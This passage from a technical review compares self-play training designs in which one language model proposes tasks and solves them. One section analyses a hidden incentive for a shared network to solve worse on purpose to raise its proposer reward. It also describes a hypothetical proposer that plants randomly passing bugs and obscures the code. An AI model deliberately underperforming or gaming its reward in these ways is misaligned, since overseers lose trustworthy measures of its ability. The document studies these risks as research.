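The theorem does not apply to ordinary proposer–solver training. A proposed program and an answer to it are different texts with different gradients, so opposite advantages would not generally cancel even if they were in the same normalization group. Nie and colleagues also exclude separate copies and separate normalization groups from the theorem.

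### Separate baselines for each role

Even when each output receives its own role's reward, a baseline that mixes the roles can distort individual updates. Suppose the solver's rewards average 0.8, the proposer's average 0.2, and each role produces half the outputs. The pooled baseline is then 0.5, so a proposal that earns 0.4 gets an advantage of −0.1, even though its reward is twice the proposer's average. Training would make most proposals less likely and most answers more likely.

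These errors average out over many samples, because a baseline that does not depend on the sampled output leaves the expected gradient unchanged. But a single batch contains a limited number of outputs, so the mismatch adds noise. In a shared network, noise from one role's outputs also affects the other role.

Absolute Zero avoids this by using a separate baseline for each role and task type. Its algorithm also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for that role and task type, which affects the balance between the roles. If λ multiplied the solver's rewards before this step, it would also multiply their standard deviation and cancel out. A coefficient changes the balance only if it is applied after normalization, for example by multiplying a loss.

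Normalization can also amplify small differences in reward. If half the proposals in a group earn 0.50 and half earn 0.55, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as in a group of answers where half earn 0 and half earn 1. The proposer's 0.05 difference, which may come mostly from chance in the eight attempts, then affects the shared weights as strongly as the difference between right and wrong answers.

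The clearest experiment on role-specific baselines is *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which trained one network to play both sides of noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. The two sides can have different prospects, for example because one moves first, so *SPIRAL* keeps a running average of the reward for each side of each game and subtracts it from that side's rewards.

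Without these baselines, the model gradually stopped reasoning before it moved. Its written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its average on reasoning benchmarks fell from 44% to 40%. With them, the reasoning stayed at roughly 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the average rose from 40% to 47%. But Liu and colleagues compared role-specific baselines only with no baseline at all, so a single baseline for both sides might have produced some of the same benefit.

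Role-specific baselines are not enough to keep learning going. In *Breaking the Impasse*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied open-ended word and bargaining games in which one network again plays both sides. Matches began to end the same way almost every time. Each side's baseline then approached that side's usual result, so the advantages approached zero and learning stopped. The same thing happens in proposer–solver training when the solver succeeds on every attempt.

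### Does selection among whole networks restore the incentive?

A policy gradient leaves out the solving term because it treats the reward as a constant. Evolutionary training instead creates several versions of a network, measures the reward each one earns, and copies the best. Each version's score already includes the effects of both the tasks and solving ability, so the method doesn't need to separate them.

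In the toy example, a network with v = 0.4 solves the hard task 60% of the time and earns an average proposer reward of 0.20. An otherwise identical network with v = −0.4 solves it 40% of the time and earns 0.30. Selecting between them on proposer reward would keep the worse solver. The same problem arises when someone trains several shared networks and keeps the one with the highest proposer reward.

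Which version is selected depends on the score used. If the score is the sum of both roles' rewards, the two versions tie, because each earns 1 in total. If the score is accuracy on an outside test, the better solver wins. In this example, the worse solver wins only when the score gives the proposer's reward more weight than the solver's. Selection among separate proposers does not create this problem if they all face the same solvers, because selecting a proposer does not also select a solver.

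Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied a closely related effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They say that an incentive is present when some behaviour would increase a learner's reward, and hidden when the training algorithm still does not teach that behaviour. They were concerned with learners that gain by changing their own future inputs, such as a news recommender that makes its readers more predictable. A shared proposer–solver network likewise has a hidden incentive to solve worse, because the policy gradient does not teach it to do so.

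One test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now and gains it a full point on the next move. The algorithm is meant to maximize only the current reward, so it should teach the agent to defect, and a plain policy gradient did.

Krueger and colleagues then trained many agents in parallel and periodically replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best. The agents often learned to cooperate, even though the reward and each agent's learning rule had not changed. The effect was stronger with larger populations and more frequent replacement. Agents that cooperated had usually cooperated on the previous move as well, so they scored better and were less likely to be replaced.

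Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past results, also revealed the incentive, even without selection among a population. It failed the test in three of five runs, where the agents kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. The algorithm sometimes explored at random but mostly repeated its previous action, so it learned to associate cooperating with the benefits of having cooperated before. A hidden incentive can therefore reappear through details of the algorithm that seem unrelated to it.

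Context swapping, a remedy tested in the same paper, moves each agent to a different copy of the environment after every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever agent arrives next. Swapping brought cooperation close to the level seen without selection in most settings, but it did not work in a simulated news recommender. A comparable remedy for self-play would have other networks solve the tasks each network proposes, so a proposer could not gain from its own weakness as a solver.

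The parallel is imperfect because in Krueger and colleagues' tests an action affects rewards at a later step, whereas in self-play the same weights affect proposing and solving within one step. The toy example shows that selection can restore the incentive in principle, but the effect may not be large in a language model, where random changes to the weights might alter the tasks much more than the solving.

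### Has anyone seen a network solve worse to earn proposer reward?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to report a shared network that solved problems worse because doing so earned proposer reward. This is mathematically possible, but the usual training method does not reward it.

The closest observation comes from a test in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, in which the model trained only on planting bugs. It still attempted repairs, which determined the proposer's reward, but those attempts did not update its weights. It got worse at outside repair tasks, which the paper attributes to the lack of repair practice. A lack of practice explains why the model did not improve, but the decline suggests that learning to plant bugs also interfered with repairing them. The toy example predicts such a decline when w enters the solver with a minus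 sign, even without any incentive to fail.

The same paper considers a proposer that plants a bug that makes tests pass at random, with the probability that maximizes the proposer's reward, then scrambles the code so that nobody can find the cause. The solver could do worse on such a task but, in the paper's words, "has no incentive to". This holds for a separate solver with its own reward, but in a shared network it also depends on the training algorithm and on how anyone selects among the resulting networks.

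The example also shows that a proposer can reach a solve rate that earns it high reward through task design alone, without random tests. The paper describes a proposer that sets only long multiplications and adds digits as the solver improves. This keeps the solve rate in the rewarded range while the solver learns little besides multiplication. A policy gradient can reward both this strategy and the use of random tests, because both work through the task-choice term.

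A falling solve rate during training would therefore be weak evidence that a network had learned to fail, because harder tasks and interference also lower the solve rate. A direct test would select some shared networks by proposer reward and others at random, then compare the two groups on the same fixed set of tasks.

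## Is the solver better when the roles have separate weights?

The algebra doesn't determine whether an update for the proposer helps or harms the solver, so researchers have to test this by training the same system both ways. Huang and colleagues did this with R-Zero, and Acikgoz and colleagues did it with Tool-R0. In both systems, the solver was better with separate weights. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *D²Evo*. In a fourth system, Creus Castanyer and colleagues found that one proposer adapter and one solver adapter beat a single network on most benchmarks.

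The effects differ in size more than this tally shows. Sharing weights lowered the solver's score by 17 points in Tool-R0 and by between 1 and 4 in R-Zero, but raised it by 1 or 2 in D²Evo.

### R-Zero with one network

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, both with the usual separate copies for proposer and solver and with a single network in both roles. Each round contains 15 solver steps. The untrained model averages 42.57 on seven mathematics benchmarks. Label accuracy is the percentage of majority-vote labels that match a stronger model's answers.

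| Solver steps | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics average, two copies | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.12 | 46.52 |
| Mathematics average, one network | 47.31 | 46.95 | 45.57 | 43.89 |
| Label accuracy, two copies | 71.0% | 56.2% | 48.8% | 42.2% |
| Label accuracy, one network | 63.4% | 46.6% | 32.6% | 33.8% |

The solver with separate weights improved for three rounds before declining, while the shared network improved for only one. After four rounds, the shared network was still slightly better than the untrained model.

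How far the shared network trails two separate copies depends on when training stops. After three rounds the gap is 3.55 points. But the shared network was best after the first round, and anyone using it would keep that checkpoint. With each version at its best, the gap is 1.81 points, and the shared network achieved 72% of the two-copy version's improvement in one round instead of three.

The first-round gap of 0.75 is too small to interpret. The paper's tables give three different mathematics averages for the two-copy solver after 45 steps: 49.93 in the main results, 49.07 in the tests that remove one component at a time, and 49.12 in this comparison. These differ by up to 0.86, more than the gap.

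A second team, Zhang and colleagues, also got a different pattern when they reran the two-copy version of R-Zero from its official code. Starting from the same 4-billion-parameter model, they got averages of 47.17, 46.83 and 46.91 after the first three rounds. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the averages were 51.87, 51.27 and 50.41. Both runs peaked after the first round, as the shared network did in the original test. Huang and colleagues present longer improvement as one of the two main advantages of separate copies, but separate copies evidently do not guarantee it.

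### Tool-R0 with one network

In Tool-R0, the proposer writes a user's request, a list of software tools and the correct call. A late example asks for business-class flights from New York to Paris for two people, plus a hotel in central Paris. The solver must choose the right tools and fill in the cities, dates and number of passengers. The benchmarks check whether the tool's name, the parameters and their values are all correct.

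Acikgoz and colleagues compared shared and separate weights on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which averages 24.85 on five benchmarks before self-play. They also tried keeping the proposer frozen at its starting weights while the solver trains.

| | Proposer trained | Proposer not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Separate weights | 47.84 | 41.65 |
| Shared weights | 30.42 | Not tested |

Sharing one network between the proposer and solver removed about three-quarters of the improvement from self-play, while freezing the proposer removed about a quarter. The solver therefore improved much more with a frozen proposer than with one that shared its weights.

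In R-Zero, the solver's mathematics average after 45 steps was 49.12 with two trained copies, 45.57 with a shared network, and 45.01 with an untrained proposer. By then, training the proposer inside the shared network was barely better than leaving it untrained, although the shared network had scored 47.31 after the first round.

The empty cell in the table is for a single network that writes tasks but trains only on solving them. Testing one would help explain the loss. Its tasks would still change during training, because every solver update changes the weights used to write them. If it scored about 42, the harm in the shared version would come mainly from the proposer's updates. If it scored about 30, the more likely cause would be the way solver training changes the tasks.

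Two systems with shared weights do include this kind of test, and training the proposer helped in both. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, a model writes planning problems, such as how to allocate limited resources, and an external program computes the best answer. The model averaged 81.6 on six benchmarks when it trained in both roles and 75.1 when it trained only as a solver.

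The other system is SPADE, in which a network writes small interactive programs and learns by acting in them. Two of the variants that Liu and colleagues tested on a 30-billion-parameter model lack the usual memory of past programs and differ only in whether the proposer trains. At their best checkpoints, the variant with a trained proposer averaged 53.2 on eight benchmarks and the other averaged 40.5. The model averaged 50.2 before this training, so training only the solver made it worse.

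These results show that proposer updates can help a shared network overall, the reverse of the pattern in Tool-R0. They do not show that sharing is the better choice, because neither system has a published version with separate weights.

Shared networks can improve at open-ended tasks such as tool use, so Acikgoz and colleagues go too far when they conclude that separate weights are essential for stable training on such tasks. Their own shared network gained 5.6 points over the untrained model. In SPADE, Liu and colleagues also trained shared networks to use tools, and the average score on three tool-use benchmarks rose by 6 to 8 points at each of the three model sizes they tried.

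### D²Evo, where sharing helped

In each of D²Evo's three rounds, the current solver attempts a collection of real mathematics problems, and the system selects those of medium difficulty. The proposer sees one of these problems with its solution and writes a new problem of similar difficulty. The solver then trains on both the real problems and the new ones. Majority voting supplies the labels for the new problems, and a stronger model, GPT-5.2, checks them.

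With shared weights, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 51.35 on mathematics, compared with 49.99 with separate weights. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 55.32 with shared weights and 53.14 with separate weights. Both models also scored about half a point higher on general reasoning with shared weights.

On the smaller model, the separate version did better on two of the seven mathematics benchmarks. More than half of the net difference between the two versions comes from the 2024 and 2025 editions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which have only 30 problems each.

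It is also unclear whether the separate version kept the feedback from the solver to the proposer. Zhang and colleagues describe the proposer's questions as the only interaction between the two separate models, but in the standard version the solver's success rate also determines the proposer's reward. If the separate version lacked that feedback, its proposer could not adjust to the solver, and the comparison measures the effect of removing the feedback as well as the effect of separating the weights. The description may mean only that the two models share no weights.

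### Overconfidence or conflicting gradients

Huang and colleagues suggest that a network answering its own questions becomes overconfident because of its internal biases. An overconfident solver's answers would agree with one another more often than their accuracy justifies. One could check this by comparing how often the shared network's majority answer and the separate solver's are wrong on questions where, say, six of ten answers agree.

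The paper does not make this comparison. It reports that the shared network's labels were less accurate. Overconfidence would explain this, but so would harder questions, badly worded questions or a weaker solver. Each version labelled its own questions, so the figures are not enough to separate these causes. A common origin is also not unique to the shared version, since R-Zero's two copies start from the same model and have the same initial biases.

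The proportion of wrong labels doesn't fully explain when the decline begins either. Huang and colleagues measured label accuracy in the two-copy version for models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. At every stage, the models' label accuracies were within four percentage points of each other, yet the smallest model's performance peaked after one round and the largest model's after three.

D²Evo also provides some evidence that a network's own questions need not become harder to label correctly. The answers its final 8-billion-parameter solver chose by voting matched GPT-5.2's for 66% of the first round's questions and 75% of the third's. Real example problems probably helped keep those questions well posed.

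In Tool-R0, Acikgoz and colleagues propose that the two roles' gradients conflict because the proposer has to explore a huge range of possible requests, while the solver has to produce exact tool calls. They argue that updating one network for both aims disturbs what it has learned for each role, so it forgets earlier skills.

One could test this explanation directly by computing both roles' average gradients at the same weights and checking whether they point in opposing directions. A simpler test is to measure the solver's score before and after each period of proposer training. The paper reports neither measurement in its main text or appendices, so the explanation is a reasonable guess.

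Zhang and colleagues measured the mathematics average of their shared 8-billion-parameter network before and after proposer training. The first period of proposer training lowered the average from 47.24 to 45.12, and the solver training that followed raised it to 52.50. The second and third periods of proposer training changed it by only +0.19 and −0.51.

The first drop is consistent with the toy account of interference, since training the network to write questions made it worse at answering them. But the drop was small compared with the later gains, and the shared solver still finished ahead of the separate one. So finding some interference is not enough to predict which arrangement will produce the better solver.

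A shared model may also fail to specialize. *Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026) describes a related system in which a generator writes responses to prompts containing images and a critic judges them. When one model played both parts, its responses improved less than when each part had its own updates. Its accuracy as a judge still rose in every role, along similar curves, so the roles did not seem to be undoing each other's progress. But it did not develop a useful critique. Over the last 91 training steps in the comparison, the critic's first judgements were right 66.0% of the time and its final ones 62.9%. These figures come from the training data. The parallel with proposers and solvers is also loose, because judging responses is a different task from writing problems.

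### The order of R-Zero's updates

R-Zero's training schedule may explain at least part of its result more simply. The proposer trains first, so in the first round of the two-copy version, the solver that produces the labels is still the base model.

If the shared version follows the same order, the network that writes its first labels has just been trained for five steps to pose questions. Any harm this training does to its answers would immediately affect those labels. The first measured gap, 71.0% against 63.4%, is consistent with this, and so is the drop Zhang and colleagues observed after their first period of proposer training.

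The 7.6-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Huang and colleagues used 500 questions in a related analysis, and if each figure here also comes from 500 questions, the gap has a standard error of about 3 points. Its true size is still quite uncertain.

The harm could then build up over rounds, because the solver trains on the labels, including the wrong ones, and the next round's proposer training starts from the resulting weights. This would fit the fact that the label gap grew from 7.6 points in the first round to 16.2 in the third, although it shrank to 8.4 in the fourth.

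If this explanation is right, the system can fix the problem by saving a copy of the shared network before training the proposer, then using that copy to score and label the new questions. The saved copy needs storage but no training. D²Evo does this in each round, using the network from before that round's proposer training to estimate each question's difficulty and vote on its answer.

D²Evo's better result can't be credited to the saved copy alone, because its real problems and GPT-5.2's checks could also explain it. Huang and colleagues also don't specify which weights label the questions in their shared version. If they already used a saved copy, then having one can't explain the difference in the first round. Running the shared version with and without a saved copy would show whether the copy is responsible.

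The explanation applies less well to Tool-R0, where the proposer supplies the correct answer. The solver still helps select the training data, because the system keeps a task only if the solver's repeated attempts consistently match the proposer's answer. With shared weights, one network would both write and check the answer, and it might misread a request the same way both times. More wrong answers could then pass the check. This effect alone seems unlikely to lower the score by 17 points, and nobody has measured it.

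### R-Zero against Absolute Zero

Huang and colleagues also compare R-Zero with Absolute Zero on general reasoning as well as mathematics. The OctoThinker models in their table are Llama models with further pretraining.

| Base model | Mathematics: R-Zero | Mathematics: Absolute Zero | General reasoning: R-Zero | General reasoning: Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.93 | 46.42 | 31.15 | 29.33 |
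| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.72 | 52.68 | 34.50 | 34.40 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 29.32 | 27.23 | 11.12 | 16.03 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 38.52 | 36.60 | 23.00 | 18.40 |

R-Zero is ahead on seven of the eight averages, one of them by only 0.1. It trails by almost five points on the eighth, general reasoning with OctoThinker-3B.

The two systems differ in many ways besides their weights, so this is much weaker evidence than the test of R-Zero against its own shared version. The five-point deficit is equally hard to attribute to separate weights.

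Even the ranking of R-Zero and Absolute Zero changes between papers. Zhang and colleagues report that R-Zero's mathematics average after three rounds is 46.91 on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, just above Absolute Zero's 46.36. On the 8-billion-parameter model it is 50.41, below Absolute Zero's 52.65. They ran R-Zero themselves but took these Absolute Zero scores from an earlier paper. The ranking on the larger model reverses because R-Zero scored lower in the rerun, while Absolute Zero's score is almost the same in both tables.

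### What a fair comparison requires

All four of these systems performed better with the arrangement they were designed around, which was separate weights for R-Zero, Tool-R0 and the adapter system, and shared weights for D²Evo. The results may still be correct, but settings chosen for one arrangement can easily put the other at a disadvantage.

A shared network may need settings suited to joint training. Liu and colleagues list several adjustments that SPADE uses to keep joint training stable. SPADE normalizes each role's advantages separately and gives extra weight to the proposer's outputs because there are fewer of them. It also delays the proposer's update until the solver has practised on the new programs, and corrects for the delay. The descriptions of the shared versions of R-Zero and Tool-R0 include no comparable steps to balance the roles.

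The number of updates is also hard to equalize. Over three rounds of R-Zero, the separate solver receives 45 updates, all for solving. A shared network on the same schedule receives those 45 and another 15 for proposing. In Tool-R0, each role trains for 150 steps, so half of a shared network's updates would be for proposing, compared with a quarter in R-Zero. That difference might be one reason sharing did more damage in Tool-R0. Giving both versions the same total number of updates would remove one imbalance but leave the shared network with fewer solving updates.

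Using separate copies doubles the number of parameters, but only the solver takes the benchmark tests, so the proposer's weights cannot help it answer. The second copy still takes up memory, and someone with room for two 4-billion-parameter models might prefer to train one model with 8 billion. In the evaluation by Huang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base scores 48.64 in mathematics before any self-play, nearly as much as the 49.12 that the 4-billion-parameter model reaches after three rounds with two copies.

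None of the three main tests includes a proper estimate of how much results vary between training runs. Acikgoz and colleagues say that limited computing power prevented a full analysis, but that preliminary repetitions varied little. Their five benchmark scores for the standard version average 47.3, not the reported 47.84, but this error is small compared with the 17-point loss. The differences in R-Zero and D²Evo are small enough for variation between runs to matter, and both papers give only one score for each version at each stage.

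The tests also cover only small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Tool-R0's large loss may be specific to the model that showed it. That model gained 23 points from self-play with separate weights, whereas the 3-billion-parameter model from the same family gained only 4.5, so a 17-point loss would leave the 3-billion-parameter model far worse than when it started.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger networks may have more capacity for both roles, because sharing gave D²Evo a bigger advantage at 8 billion parameters than at 4 billion. SPADE's gains over the untrained model also grew with size, from 5.2 points at 4 billion parameters to 8.1 at 30 billion. But two sizes are weak evidence of a trend, and larger models could benefit more from SPADE for reasons unrelated to sharing.

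Many systems still use one arrangement without testing the other. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) uses separate weights for the proposer and solver, and says in a footnote that sharing them is possible but was not explored.

A better test would tune both versions with the same computing budget, repeat each several times, and label the questions using weights saved before proposer training. To find out whether sharing harms the questions or the solver itself, researchers could also train fresh copies of the base model on each version's questions, with reliable answers supplied from outside. If the fresh copies did equally well, the shared network's questions would be as useful as the separate proposer's, and the harm would come from its answering or its labels.

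## What does the proposer learn about the solver?

A proposer needs information about what the solver can do to write tasks of a suitable difficulty. In both designs, the proposer gets some of this information through its reward, which depends on the solver's measured solve rate. The two roles also start from the same pretrained model, so both begin with whatever that model learned about hard and easy problems. Sharing weights adds another source of information, because every update from solving also changes the proposer.

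### What a solve rate conveys

When the solver attempts an Absolute Zero task eight times, the number of correct answers can take nine values, but the proposer can receive only eight rewards, because its reward is zero both when every attempt fails and when every attempt succeeds. A reward of zero therefore doesn't indicate whether the next task should be easier or harder. With eight possible rewards, a valid task gives the proposer at most three bits of information. The solver's wrong answers contain much more, such as which line of a program it misread, but the proposer receives none of this.

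The starting model also limits what the proposer can learn from solve rates. Chae and colleagues gave Absolute Zero models and their untrained base models many attempts at the same benchmark problems. The trained models did better when only a few attempts were allowed per problem. With many attempts, the base models solved slightly more problems, though the difference was not statistically significant. They argue that self-play makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already find, but doesn't enable it to solve new problems. If so, the solver will fail all eight attempts at any task the starting model could not solve, and the proposer will get zero reward, just as it does for a task that is too easy.

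Chae and colleagues also found that self-play changed 54.3% of the parameters in Absolute Zero's 7-billion-parameter coding model, more than ordinary reinforcement learning on fixed problems did. The proposer and solver share these parameters, so the count does not separate the effects of the two roles.

A system can also keep information about the solver outside both networks. *Skill Self-Play* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, a different team from R-Zero's) stores "skills", which are packages of instructions, examples and checks for one kind of task. The system records how each skill's earlier tasks turned out and uses these statistics to choose which skill goes into the proposer's prompt.

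In a test on tool use, the solver succeeded on about 57% of attempts at tasks written with a skill, compared with 75% for tasks the same proposer wrote without one. The weights were the same, so the difference came from the prompts and the extra checks that skills provide. In ordinary self-play without skills, the solver succeeded on 70% of attempts, even though the proposer and solver were separate copies and the reward was highest at 50%. The rate was above 50% partly because a filter rejects a task unless the solver's most common answer matches the proposer's, which removes many hard tasks.

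### Feedback from an old solver

A proposer that trains against a frozen solver learns about that solver, which may differ from the one its tasks will train. Suppose the frozen solver gets task A right 50% of the time and task B right 20% of the time. Under a reward that peaks at 50%, A earns 1 and B earns 0.4. If training has since raised the current solver's rates to 80% and 50%, A should earn 0.4 and B should earn 1, but the proposer still gets the higher reward for A.

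In Absolute Zero, the solver's scores for the proposer's tasks are never more than one update old, but the delay is longer in R-Zero and Skill Self-Play. In each round of Skill Self-Play's tool-use training, the current solver scores the proposer's tasks, then the proposer takes 5 update steps and the solver takes 15. The proposer that writes the next round's tasks has therefore learned only from the solver as it was before those 15 steps.

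Huang and colleagues tested the effect of a growing delay by freezing the solver that supplies the scores while the solver being trained continued to improve. They also tried freezing the proposer. The table gives the trained solver's average score on seven tool-use tests. The 4-billion-parameter model it started from scored 60.2.

| | Scores from the current solver | Scores from a frozen solver |
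|---|---|---|
| Proposer trained | 66.7 | 63.7 |
| Proposer frozen | 64.6 | 63.5 |

Outdated scores lowered performance by 3.0 points when the proposer was training. Part of that drop came from task selection, because the system also uses the scores to choose tasks for the solver. A frozen proposer cannot learn from the scores, so the 1.1-point drop in the frozen-proposer row isolates this effect. The other 1.9 points depend on the proposer's training.

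In the table, training the proposer added 2.1 points with current scores but only 0.2 with outdated ones. Almost all the benefit therefore depended on up-to-date information about the solver. The paper gives one score for each version, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

The frozen proposer still helped the solver gain 4.4 points over the starting model. Its only information about the solver came from their shared pretraining, although the system still chose suitable skills and tasks for the proposer.

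### PopuLoRA's drift towards trivial programs

The tasks in PopuLoRA's single-network baseline did not stay hard, even with up-to-date scores. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained adapters on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, using Absolute Zero's three kinds of task, its Python check and its reward for difficulty. One adapter plays both roles in the baseline, while the main version has four proposer adapters and four solver adapters.

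At each step, the system pairs every proposer with a solver, favouring pairs of similar strength according to TrueSkill, a rating method for competitive games. The proposer writes 72 tasks and gets a higher reward when that solver fails more often, as long as the solver succeeds at least once. Every ten steps, the system replaces the lowest-rated adapter in each role with a randomly altered copy of a stronger adapter or a mixture of two.

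Over 200 steps, the baseline's solve rate rose almost to 100%. Its programs became shorter and less deeply nested, with fewer variables and branches, and its responses shrank to about 250 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Training had stalled, because a solver that always succeeds has nothing left to learn from its tasks. The population's programs became more complex on all four measures, and its responses grew to about 1,000 tokens. Its solve rates rose and fell as the advantage shifted back and forth between proposers and solvers.

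By step 100, the baseline had produced a program whose only instruction was "return number * 3". The paper shows it beside a much longer program from the population, but the comparison is uneven because the researchers chose the most trivial baseline program at that step and a population program of median complexity. The downward trend in the baseline's average complexity is better evidence of drift.

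In the main text, the population averaged 27.0 on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competitive-programming problems, against 17.3 for the baseline, and 38.2 against 34.1 on mathematics. The population trains eight adapters instead of one, but takes only an estimated 1.31 times as long (80 hours instead of 61) because all the adapters use the same base model. Each adapter receives as many updates as the baseline's, so the population receives eight times as many in total.

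### One proposer and one solver

The main comparison changes whether the roles share weights, but it also adds rival adapters, matchmaking and the replacement of weak members. The paper's appendix includes a simpler version with one proposer adapter and one solver adapter, which comes closer to testing separation alone. The scores for four and eight pairs are averages over their solvers.

| | LiveCodeBench | Coding average | Mathematics average | All ten benchmarks |
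|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 14.3 | 53.9 | 32.3 | 38.8 |
| One adapter in both roles | 16.5 | 54.5 | 37.1 | 42.3 |
| One pair, proposer | 16.6 | 56.4 | 39.9 | 44.9 |
| One pair, solver | 17.3 | 57.1 | 40.4 | 45.4 |
| Four pairs | 27.4 | 58.9 | 39.8 | 45.5 |
| Eight pairs, after 100 steps | 20.9 | 56.8 | 36.4 | 42.5 |

The solver from the single pair scored 3.1 points higher than the shared adapter and nearly the same as the solvers from four pairs. The four-pair version's advantage was mostly on LiveCodeBench, where it led by ten points. It did slightly worse than the single pair in mathematics.

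These scores help explain an apparent contradiction in the paper. Creus Castanyer and colleagues say that the alternating dynamics "require a population", but they conclude that separating the roles is "the primary driver" of the improvement. The single pair avoided the baseline's near-perfect solve rate, though its oscillations were weaker. Separation may therefore prevent the stall and account for most of the overall gain, while a population is needed for the large gain on LiveCodeBench.

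However, the evidence for separation is weaker than the 3.1-point gap suggests. The baseline's mathematics average is 34.1 in the main text but 37.1 in the appendix, with a spread of 4.0. On each of the eight benchmarks listed in the main text, the baseline's score is one standard deviation from the appendix's mean, to within rounding, as would happen if the appendix averaged two runs. In that case, the other run would have scored about 40.2 in mathematics and 44.5 overall, close to the single pair's 40.4 and 45.4.

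The two sets of figures also differ on individual tests. According to the main text, the population beat the baseline on every mathematics benchmark, but in the appendix the baseline is ahead on two of the seven. The gain on LiveCodeBench is better supported, since the two implied baseline runs would have scored about 16 and 17, far below the population's 27.

### Does a shared proposer estimate difficulty for itself?

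Creus Castanyer and colleagues attribute the drift to "self-calibration". In their account, a shared network estimates the difficulty of its own tasks and settles on ones it can reliably write and solve. Separate solvers would fix this by providing an independent judgement.

But in both versions, Python checks eight real attempts and the fraction correct determines the reward, without any estimate from the proposer. The reward is zero if the solver always gets a program right, so the shared adapter gained no difficulty reward for writing trivial programs. The Python check also rules out inaccurate labels, which might have contributed to the decline of R-Zero's shared version, where the majority-vote labels were less accurate. So if sharing caused the drift, it must have done so through the weights.

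One pressure towards simple programs exists in either design. The following calculation is this reference's own. A valid but trivial program earns 0, and an invalid one earns −1. Suppose a more ambitious program is invalid with probability q and earns r on average when it is valid. Its expected reward is

(1 − q)r − q

which is above 0 only if q is less than r/(1 + r). When r is 0.65, the ambitious program is worth attempting unless it fails the validity checks more than 39% of the time. If the solver improves until r is only 0.1, the limit falls to 9%. A strong solver therefore makes it safer to write something trivial, even though the reward is meant to encourage difficulty.

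Separate proposers face this pressure too, so sharing must have some further effect if it explains the difference. Practice at solving may change how the network writes programs. In induction tasks, the solver gets a reward for any program that works, however simple. Zhao and colleagues found that Absolute Zero's solver wrote slightly less complex programs than the proposer did for the same function. In a shared network, training on these answers could make proposed programs simpler as well. But the finding also shows that one network can still write programs differently in each role.

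Sharing might also make the tasks less varied. Entropy, which measures how spread out a model's choices are, fell nearly to zero in PopuLoRA's baseline but not among the population's proposers. A policy gradient can reinforce only what the model samples. If a network almost always writes the same few kinds of program, it will rarely produce a harder one that could earn a reward.

Chae and colleagues also saw entropy fall in Absolute Zero. In a 3-billion-parameter model, entropy stayed higher when only the solver's outputs updated the network. They suggest that updates from both roles double the pressure on the network. With separate adapters, each adapter would receive only the pressure from its own role.

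A missing experiment could separate these explanations from PopuLoRA's own. It would train several adapters to both propose and solve tasks, with each solving only tasks proposed by the others. Each proposer would then have an independent solver, but its weights would still receive both proposer and solver updates. If the tasks stayed hard, that would support PopuLoRA's explanation, but if they became trivial, interference within the shared weights would more likely be the cause.

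### Shared networks whose tasks became harder

Absolute Zero's results show that a shared network does not necessarily drift towards easy tasks. Zhao and colleagues tracked two measures of program complexity during training, one scoring how hard the code is to follow and the other based on its operators and the values they act on. Both rose, although neither was part of the reward. Two measures of variety also rose, one based on how much each program differed from the examples in its prompt and the other on how often the same answers recurred.

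More complex programs are not always harder to solve, but in the test described earlier, Chae and colleagues found that Absolute Zero's later tasks were harder too. They used the same Qwen2.5-Coder-7B model as PopuLoRA.

Absolute Zero produced trivial tasks under one set of instructions. When Zhao and colleagues asked the proposer to build new programs out of earlier ones, it often wrote programs that returned an earlier program's result unchanged. These looked more elaborate but were no harder. The researchers abandoned the method after finding no significant benefit.

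PopuLoRA's shared baseline differs from Absolute Zero in several ways, any of which could have made it less stable. Absolute Zero trains the whole network, whereas PopuLoRA's baseline trains one rank-32 adapter, which has to hold everything learned for both roles. The adapter is attached only to the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of a text. Its learning rate is also 50 times higher, though adapters often need higher learning rates than full networks. Finally, PopuLoRA describes normalizing advantages across a mixed batch and doesn't mention Absolute Zero's separate advantage baselines for each role and task type.

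Absolute Zero's published scores suggest that full training made a large difference, but the comparison with PopuLoRA is not controlled. Zhao and colleagues report an average of 39.1 on six mathematics benchmarks for their shared network built on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. PopuLoRA's four solvers average 32.3 on the same six. Both papers report about 24 for the untrained model. Absolute Zero trained for longer, and the two teams may have tested their models differently. When Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested a released Absolute Zero model themselves, their best PopuLoRA solver equalled or beat it on most benchmarks.

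A third team also trained a shared Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with Absolute Zero's original reward, as a baseline for *CompassPlay*. Its coding average rose from 55.0 to 57.4 between roughly steps 110 and 170, and its mathematics average rose from 43.7 to 46.9. PopuLoRA's baseline had already produced its example of a trivial program by step 100. The shared network in *CompassPlay* continued to learn after that step, though the paper does not report how complex its tasks were.

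Together, these results make it unlikely that sharing alone explains PopuLoRA's drift. Sharing may still make drift more likely under some training settings, and the comparison with a single pair of adapters is consistent with that.

### Rewarding the proposer for where the solver moves

Even a perfectly accurate solve rate doesn't measure what the solver would learn from a task. Two tasks that the solver each gets right half the time can exercise different skills, and only one may help with the problems that matter. CompassPlay rewards the proposer based on the direction in which a task would move the solver's weights.

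The calculation uses a loss, a number that is high when the solver assigns a low probability to a correct solution. Let g be the gradient of the loss on a proposed task, and let h be the average gradient on a set of reference problems. A training step of size η on the proposed task changes the solver's weights by −ηg. For a small step, this lowers the reference loss by about

η⟨g, h⟩

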